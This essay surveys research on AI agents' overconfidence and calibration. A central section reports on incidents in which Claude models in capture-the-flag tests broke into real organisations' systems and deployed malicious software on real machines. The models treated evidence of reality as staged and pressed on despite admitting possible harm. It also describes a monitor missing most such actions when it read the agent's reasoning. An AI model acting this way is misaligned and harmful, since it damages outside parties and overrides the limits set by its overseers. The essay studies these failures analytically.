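In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write software. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change existing programs and automated tests check whether the changes work. The average task requires changing 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success.

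The second agent gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after reviewing the finished change. In another version of the review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. It could read files but not run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
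| Average estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All of these average estimates are at least 20 points too high. The Brier scores range from 0.26 to 0.77, so each model would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The errors are mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

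Seeing the finished work did not help the agents tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the assessing agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After it read a plausible-looking change, its estimate rose to 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent shown a finished solution focuses more on how reasonable it looks and less on how hard the task was.

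The evidence for this is weak, though. The AUROC fell for all three models, but each fall was well within the margin of error. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The three models also attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered its confidence considerably. In a task from an online library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line addition that turned out to fail. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would leave the new field out of its output, and was only 25% confident.

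Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Searching for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Subtracting 11 or 12 points from every estimate would have the same benefit, and a standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews did much better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests both models found some real faults, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

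Confidence also fell while the agents worked. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed, so the drop isn't evidence that it was noticing trouble. Between the halfway and three-quarter points, its average estimate must have passed the true rate of 27%, and it would then have seemed well calibrated on average. Yet its AUROC was 0.52 at both points, which means it could barely distinguish the tasks it would solve from those it would fail. Gemini was an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as it worked. In Lin and colleagues' tests of longer tasks, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

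Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether the task would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared verdicts were correct. After a search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those verdicts were correct. The models were all biased towards optimism, so their agreement added little evidence that they were right.

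The study doesn't show how well agents would judge their work if they could test it, as working programmers do. It covers only coding, and Gemini's results are based on only 22 successes. Newer models have appeared since, including those described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about the newest systems, but two later experiments found overconfidence in more recent models.

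### Open conjectures and terminal tasks

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on research mathematics. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. It had to choose ones it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling and give a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on them until September 1.

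The experimenters removed 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight had already been solved, including five that the model had wrongly listed as open. Three had no clear true-or-false statement, and in two the model had exploited a condition missing from the wording. For the remaining 87, the model's forecasts of its chance of success averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. A program called Lean checked the proofs, although some assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

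| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were badly calibrated but informative. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with little time would do well to start with the problems that had the highest forecasts, as long as she didn't expect most of them to be solved. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem for a full proof. It reduced the problem it had forecast at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

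With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain by about 0.2 either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger because some problems were linked, with one argument settling two of them and another settling three. The model also chose the problems itself. This doesn't excuse its miscalibration, but a forecaster that picks its most promising cases from a larger set will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, so the model might look less overconfident on problems someone else chose. Khaitan and colleagues also didn't fix how much effort each problem received.

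In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by typing commands, for example to configure a server or repair a program. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading model whose weights are public, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model read a task description and estimated its chance of success, then made 32 separate attempts. The average predictions below are calculated from the reported success rates and gaps.

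| Model | Success rate, easier set | Average prediction | Success rate, harder set | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The large model was overconfident by 13 to 15 points and the small ones by 22 to 41. But on the easier set, the three models' predictions differed by only 9 points, while their success rates differed by 31. GLM-5.2 seems to have been better calibrated there mainly because it succeeded more often. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

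The models also had trouble recognising which finished attempts had succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every task and asked it to choose the one most likely to have worked. On the easier set of tasks, a random choice would have picked a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have done so 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% and GLM-5.2 reached 65%. On one task that Qwen3.5-9B had solved in only one of its 32 attempts, it judged 31 of them to be successful.

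This part of the experiment gives stronger evidence that the large model has better judgment, because every judge chose from the same attempts. But it included only one large model, and the judges read records of the attempts without running any tests of their own. Suvarna and colleagues report no AUROC for the predictions, so the study doesn't show how well any of the models could tell in advance which tasks it would fail.

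### When longer reasoning raises confidence

Many recent models reason at length in writing before they answer, and users can often choose how long they reason. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how this reasoning affects the models' confidence. They tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five sets of questions, and varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

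On average, longer reasoning improved accuracy and calibration, but the results depended on whether it helped the models find the answer. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more than accuracy did. A model that doesn't know a fact probably can't work it out by reasoning for longer, but the extra reasoning can still make it more confident in its answer.

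Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every setting. On these questions, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 points with more reasoning, and Claude's by 2. Because all the answers were wrong, a larger calibration error means higher confidence, so the models became more confident in their mistakes when they reasoned for longer. The result doesn't show whether their confidence in correct answers rose by more, which would have improved discrimination.

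They then gave a fresh copy of each model the written reasoning and asked for a new estimate. A neutral request made calibration slightly worse on average. A request to find flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. The coding agents, including a later Claude model, all became less confident when told to look for faults, so the effect seems to vary with the model and the task.

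A newer test also suggests that more reasoning can help up to a point. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at the lowest level, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at the highest.

### Does calibration improve with capability?

*ConfidenceBench* offers some of the best evidence that larger models judge their own errors better. Its designers keep its 200 multiple-choice questions private so that models can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions involve spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic, some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Among 15 models, the larger one in each family and generation always had the better Brier score.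 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small but recent model, did worst by far, at 0.367.

However, a Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence improved its score by only 0.04. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer gained about 0.10 by varying it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the volunteer just behind the two best models, but the volunteer seems to have had a better sense of which answers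 were wrong. This is only one person, and the models' scores were somewhat worse because they stated 25% confidence on unknowable questions that they guessed correctly more often than that.

Other results point the other way. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no systematic link, across five models of very different sizes, between a model's size and how well it gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers 90–100% confidence, and that the tested models were right far less often than that. Claude Fable 5, another recent model, spread its confidence more widely.

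Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in difficulty. If a model is always about 85% confident, its calibration error will shrink as its accuracy approaches 85%, even though it has become no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Across the five sets of questions that Mei and colleagues used, calibration error fell almost exactly in step with rising accuracy for three of the four models, and less closely for Claude. When a new model gets a harder set of problems, such as open conjectures, calibration error rises again. None of these experiments made the fairer comparison, which would give each model tasks that it solves about half the time and measure both calibration and AUROC.

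Developers' own reports don't settle the question. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model hallucinates, or states invented facts, markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty and that this model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But a model can hallucinate less because it knows more or declines more questions, and still be just as sure of its remaining errors. Claims like these should therefore come with calibration curves and AUROC figures.

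### What models can detect about their own errors

A model may contain better information about its mistakes than its stated confidence suggests. In one experiment Agolli describes, Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the model's internal activity as it produced the answer. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.74. Sometimes a model's internal states indicated the correct answer while the model kept giving a wrong one.

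The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the classifier had learned from examples marked right or wrong. The classifier also worked much worse on other sets of questions, so it may have picked up signs of error specific to one kind of question. Since it reads the internal states from outside, its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models use their confidence when deciding whether to change an answer. They measured Gemma 3 12B's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its own answer, then gave it contrary advice. The model readily changed its answer when its confidence was below a certain level, but abruptly stopped doing so above that level. This shows that confidence predicts when the model will keep its answer, but not that it does so in the right cases. Models also gave contrary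 advice more weight than Bayes' rule would, and a model that saw its earlier answer again became more confident in it, which resembles counting the same evidence twice.

Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reported that internal representations of confidence cause models to decline questions. However, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence models state in words doesn't guide whether they decline, even when the penalties for a wrong answer make declining the best choice. If both are right, the confidence that governs a model's behaviour differs from the confidence it reports. Someone who wants to know when a model will decline should then test its behaviour, because its stated confidence may not predict it.

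Experiments on introspection test more directly whether a model's reports depend on its internal states. Jack Lindsey planted the representation of a known concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model about its own state. The most capable models detected the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and Lindsey concluded that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only in simple tasks. Neither experiment tests whether a model can detect its own mistakes. A model might notice an artificial disturbance such as a planted concept and still overlook a gap in its proof.

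Some failures may also come from asking an agent for a single confidence figure. An agent can be unsure because its next step is difficult or because its instructions are incomplete, and it should ask the user a question only in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models report the two kinds of uncertainty separately on tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. A combined score measured how many incomplete requests the agents caught and how many of their questions were warranted. In simulated household tasks, this score was on average 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. The gain may come partly from the prompt, which directs the agent's attention to missing details, and asking questions at the right time doesn't show that either figure is calibrated.

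A model's explanation of its mistakes can be even less reliable than its confidence ratings. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a young author's writing and tended to mistake the style of a passage for a sign of the writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. A person who checked only the low-confidence answers from Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok would have tended to miss their errors. One model explained in detail how its own errors arose, yet in blind tests it was the least accurate and the most confident. This was a single narrow task, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's fluent account of a past mistake as evidence that it can avoid the next one.

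## What happens when an agent misjudges whether its surroundings are real?

An agent can judge each step of its work sensibly and still be wrong about where it is working. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems.

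### Three models with the same false instruction

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Its mistake was mainly about permission. For a longer assessment in September, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the record and questioned them. Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. They also changed what it had seen. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it engaged the system from 69% to 23%.

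Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that if the internet it had reached was real, publishing malicious software there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems.

The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It decided it was in a replica of the entire internet and broke into a system unrelated to the exercise. Later it recognised the name of a real company, concluded that its target was real, and stopped.

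### Would a real environment have looked different?

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for thinking its surroundings were staged. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites), and the system date was in 2026. To weigh either reason, an agent has to ask how likely it would be to observe the same thing in a real environment.

Unfamiliar certificate authorities are weak evidence of a simulation. A simulated internet might well issue its own certificates, but a model can also fail to recognise genuine authorities. If it would meet unfamiliar authorities 90% of the time in a simulation and 30% of the time on the real internet, the observation triples the odds of a simulation, a modest increase that contrary evidence can outweigh.

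The date is not evidence of a simulation, because the test took place in 2026 and a simulated computer was no more likely to show that year than a real one, which was almost certain to. The argument works only for an agent that is sure it is still 2025. A language model can easily make this mistake, because its training data end some time before anyone uses it. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025. Its belief about the date could have been wrong, but it took the mismatch as a problem with its surroundings.

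Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, which was a good reason to believe it. Designers of such tests also add realistic details on purpose, so a target that looks real may not be. But like any report, that instruction could have been false.

### When every fact counts as staged

Suppose an agent is told that its targets are simulated, and such instructions are wrong one time in 200. The agent therefore begins with a credence of 0.5% that the targets are real. It then finds payment pages, security checks and thousands of working websites. Only one simulation in ten is elaborate enough to reproduce all such details, so however many the agent finds, they can multiply the odds that the targets are real by at most ten. This raises its credence to about 5%. The same limit applied to the sensor that might be stuck.

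An agent can stay too confident that it is in a simulation if it revises that hypothesis to fit whatever it observes. Suppose it starts with "this is a simulation", sees something that few simulations would contain, and switches to "this is a simulation that contains exactly this". The new hypothesis fits each fact as well as the hypothesis that the surroundings are real, so every likelihood ratio between the two is 1 and no later observation can count against it. The agent should have lowered its credence in a simulation when it made the switch, because elaborate simulations are rarer than simple ones.

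Mythos 5 mistook real systems for parts of a simulation. After finding many real websites, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' automated scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

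Some of that gap is legitimate, because the fresh copies received each result without the surrounding context and answered a direct question that rarely came up in the original model's reasoning. But signs of reality are still evidence of reality when an instruction makes a simulation more probable. The agent just needs more of them to conclude that its surroundings are real.

The internal research model ran tests but interpreted them unevenly. It read 31% of its results as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a fresh copy. When Anthropic asked it about this, it always conceded at least some bias, and in one answer it admitted that it had held evidence of reality to a much higher standard than evidence of a simulation. This is incoherent, because if an implausibly fast reply would raise the probability of a simulation, a reply at normal speed has to lower it. An agent can guard against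 this bias by writing down, before it runs a test, what each result would mean.

Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right there. The same habit is badly miscalibrated on the open internet, because its record of being right comes from training environments.

### How sure an agent must be before it acts

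The agent didn't need to settle the question in order to make the right decision. Suppose that an action gains 1 point if the target is simulated and does 100 points of harm if it is real, while holding back scores 0. With a 5% chance that the target is real, the expected score is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05.

The agent should therefore hold back even though it is 95% sure it is in a simulation. Acting becomes worthwhile only when the chance of a real target falls below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Counting the unfamiliar certificates at full strength would lower that chance from 5% to about 1.6%, which is still too high.

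In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The question contained no evidence about the target, so the model seems to have adjusted its belief to fit its plan. More generally, when Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it reverted to certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

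An agent also needs a working way to stop. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay soon after its original target went offline. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task eight times. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model eventually broke into a stranger's machine.

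### How Anthropic's reading changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). It thought the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. It said only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

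When Anthropic replayed the newest model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would probably stop within 130 actions. If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In its September assessment, the company also conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. The best evidence for recklessness comes from replays of the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model said the target might be real in 11% of replays, and in 88% when signs that the internet was real were added. It went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases.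 Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet always kept it from attacking by that route.

A mistaken observation therefore explains only part of what Mythos 5 did, since a more accurate belief barely changed its behaviour. The internal research model's behaviour depended more on its belief. It always stopped when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when they inserted one that it was simulated.

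These are all Anthropic's own findings about its own models, and they rely heavily on other models to classify the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to investigate for at least eight weeks, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings. A review that METR did publish in October, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relies solely on a risk report from August. METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

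### How an early misreading spreads

The runs in these incidents lasted for hours, and Mythos 5's run took almost 1,900 actions. Over a long task, even a small error rate makes a mistake likely. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 90%, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable. At 99% reliability, catching and repairing half of the mistakes would raise the chance of finishing with none left unrepaired from 37% to about 61%.

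That calculation treats all mistakes alike, but an early misreading usually does more damage than a late one. If an agent decides at step 5 that a real system is simulated, the next 95 steps may all follow sensibly from that belief. Someone who checked each step on the assumption that the earlier ones were correct would find only one error in 100 steps.

A language-model agent adds each conclusion to a written history and reads that history before its next step, so it can later mistake a guess for an established fact. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) calls this process a "Spiral of Hallucination". For example, an agent may be 80% sure of one claim and 80% sure of a second if the first is true. If its notes record the claims without the probabilities, it will treat both as certain, although the chance that both are true is 64%.

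Something similar seems to have happened to Mythos 5's doubts. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 it did so in about 15%, although the systems were as real as before. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

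The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result in a separate test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before its attack, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the people were real. It had become convinced by reading its own progress notes that its approach was sound.

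The error can also spread to whoever checks the work. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results.

### Keeping probabilities outside the model

As one remedy, Chattopadhayay and Halder propose that the agent stop relying on the written history and use a separate program to hold its beliefs as probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. The language model receives only these probabilities and chooses an action. Two histories that support the same probabilities therefore give it the same input, whereas in an ordinary agent a difference in wording can change the decision. They tested the design on a simulated network attack and on a standard puzzle in which an agent listens at two doors to work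 out which one hides a tiger. They report better results, calibration and consistency than six alternatives, including an agent that described its beliefs in ordinary language.

Such a program is only as reliable as its observation model. In Anthropic's tests, it would have helped only if someone had included a state in which the instruction was false. Without that state, the program would have assigned a probability of 1 to the simulation however real the internet looked, and the language model could no longer have checked the history for signs that something was wrong. Someone also has to convert web pages and error messages into observations the program can use. If the agent does this itself, it can label everything as staged before any calculation begins. Anthropic's experiment suggests giving this conversion to a fresh copy of the agent that sees one result at a time, although errors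 shared by all the copies would remain.

Zhang and colleagues keep the history but add the agent's confidence in each step and its reasons for doubt. When its confidence falls below a threshold, the agent has to reconsider the step using those reasons. In simulated household tasks, recording confidence and doubts reduced the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.31 to 0.11. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.26 to 0.22, so most of the gain probably came from correcting the agent's overall level of confidence rather than from better distinguishing successes from failures.

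The method also depends on the agent having doubts to record. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation would pass a 90% threshold and carry on. When the possible harm is 100 times the benefit, the threshold has to be about 99%, so a designer can't use the same threshold for every action.

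## Does greater capability reduce the need for self-doubt?

A more capable model than Mythos 5 might have recognised the certificate authorities and known what year it was. It would then have had two fewer reasons to mistake the real internet for a simulation. In general, an agent with a better model of the world makes fewer mistakes, so it gains less by looking for them. An agent that catches half of its errors on review will catch one for every 20 tasks it reviews if it errs in one task out of ten, but only one for every 20,000 if it errs in one out of 10,000.

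Greater capability should also improve self-knowledge. A capable agent can check a result by several methods, keep a more detailed record of its judgments and test its instruments more thoroughly. Larger language models are often better at estimating how likely their answers are to be correct, although the evidence is mixed. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent system to make almost no mistakes, because it could simulate the world from the atoms up. A simulation made of millions of identical parts has few adjustable numbers, so it needs little data and should stay accurate in situations nobody has observed.

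In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI systems have become smarter without a matching improvement in metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. Human experts need metacognition too. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

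### Harder tasks

Users usually give a better agent harder tasks. Suppose one agent fails 10% of the time when it repairs small bugs and 60% of the time when it rewrites whole programs. Its successor fails 1% of the time on repairs and 10% of the time on rewrites. A company that used the old agent for repairs may well use the new one for rewrites. It will then see the same 10% failure rate, and each failure will probably do more damage. If the new agent judged itself by its record on repairs, it would be 99% confident in its rewrites, even though only 90% of them succeed.

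Some problems also remain hard for more intelligent agents. Johnson and colleagues list cases in which nobody can enumerate the possible outcomes, the underlying process keeps changing, or finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing. Competition adds another difficulty because an agent's rivals may improve as fast as it does.

This argument shows that a falling error rate on familiar tasks is a poor measure of how much self-doubt an agent needs. It doesn't imply that the agent will misjudge itself. It also depends on how people use agents, since the company could leave the new agent on repairs and have a tenth of the failures. The severity of errors matters too. If errors become ten times rarer but a hundred times more harmful, the expected harm grows tenfold.

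### Choosing the best of many estimates

A capable agent can compare more plans before it chooses one, which creates a problem. If it picks the plan with the highest estimated value, it will tend to pick one that it has overestimated, even if its estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Similarly, the builder who submits the lowest bid for a contract has probably underestimated the cost.

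The effect is strongest when all the plans are equally good, because then only the errors decide which one wins. The table shows how much the winner's estimate exceeds its true value on average, measured in standard deviations of the errors. It assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The figures for up to 10 plans are Smith and Winkler's, as reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The others come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

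| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1 million | 4.87 |

These figures rise slowly, so better estimates can make up for a longer search. An agent that compares 1,000 plans instead of 10 will overestimate the winner no more than before if it cuts its typical error by a little more than half.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse never makes an agent with unbiased estimates underestimate the winner on average. The agent chose the plan with the highest estimate, so the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan. The winner's true value is no higher than the best plan's. The agent therefore overestimates the winner by at least as much as it overestimates the best plan, and its overestimate of the best plan averages zero because its estimates are unbiased.

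Real differences between the plans weaken the curse. If the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate is only 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction, after a simulation error had given them 0.22 instead of 0.54. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because they raise or lower all the estimates together without changing the ranking.

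*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that an agent under the curse may still be making good decisions. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the agent is wrong only about how good it is. But Gwern points out in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that the best-looking option becomes less likely to be the best as the number of options grows.

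The overestimate does lead to bad decisions when the agent could also do nothing, because it knows what doing nothing is worth. Suppose every available plan does 2 points of harm, and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the agent considers 10 plans, there is a 21% chance that at least one will look beneficial. If it considers 1,000, it is practically certain to find one. In this case, an agent that can search more plans does more harm, unless it allows for its own errors.

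### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy reading and combine it with a prior. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, then

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²),

where σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_true is that of the true values. When all the plans are equally good, σ_true is 0, so α is 0 as well. Every corrected estimate then equals the prior mean, and the winner of 1,000 looks no better than the rest.

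The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applies the formula to imaginary charities. The number of lives they save per million dollars has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. This gives α = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. The same factor is correct however many charities the agent compares. On average, the best-looking of 30 charities appears to save about 228 lives and actually saves about 183, while the best-looking of 1,000 appears to save about 362 and actually saves about 290.

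The correction works because it gives the agent a figure that is right on average across cases with the same estimate, and the estimate is what the agent knows when it decides. An unbiased estimate is instead right on average across cases with the same true value, which the agent doesn't know.

The correction can also change which option the agent should choose. titotal made half of the 30 charities speculative by giving them errors four times as large, which lowers their α to 0.2. The speculative charities were no better than the others on average, yet one of them ranked first in 93% of the simulations. An agent that ignored them saved nearly twice as many lives as one that chose the charity with the highest estimate. After the correction, the agent chose a charity from the well-evidenced group 90% of the time. Its choice between the two groups was right 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

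In practice, the agent has to work out both standard deviations from estimates that mix true differences with errors. If large errors are as common as Bailey found them to be in science, the bell-curve formula will correct too little. If the errors are correlated and the agent assumes they aren't, it will correct too much. Partly because of such difficulties, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, though it multiplies one poorly replicated estimate, for treating intestinal worms, by 0.13. Ben-Haim, who also asks where the probabilities would come from, explores a different rule, which favours the plan that would still give an acceptable result under the largest errors.

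A more capable agent could learn the size of its errors from a long record of predictions and results. It could then avoid the optimizer's curse, but only if it distrusts its estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. The more plans it compares, the more it loses by failing to do this.

### What an agent can't measure about itself

In the comments on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader hopes that a superintelligence would be less prone than people to misjudge what it knows. Another expects the problem to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it and a mind probably can't fully model itself.

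In 1995 the physicist Thomas Breuer published a theorem that supports part of that reply. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that each state of a whole system determines the state of any observer inside it. If two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart. Breuer proved that at least one such pair exists for any observer that is only a part of what it measures. Outside quantum mechanics, this is because the whole can vary in more ways than the part.

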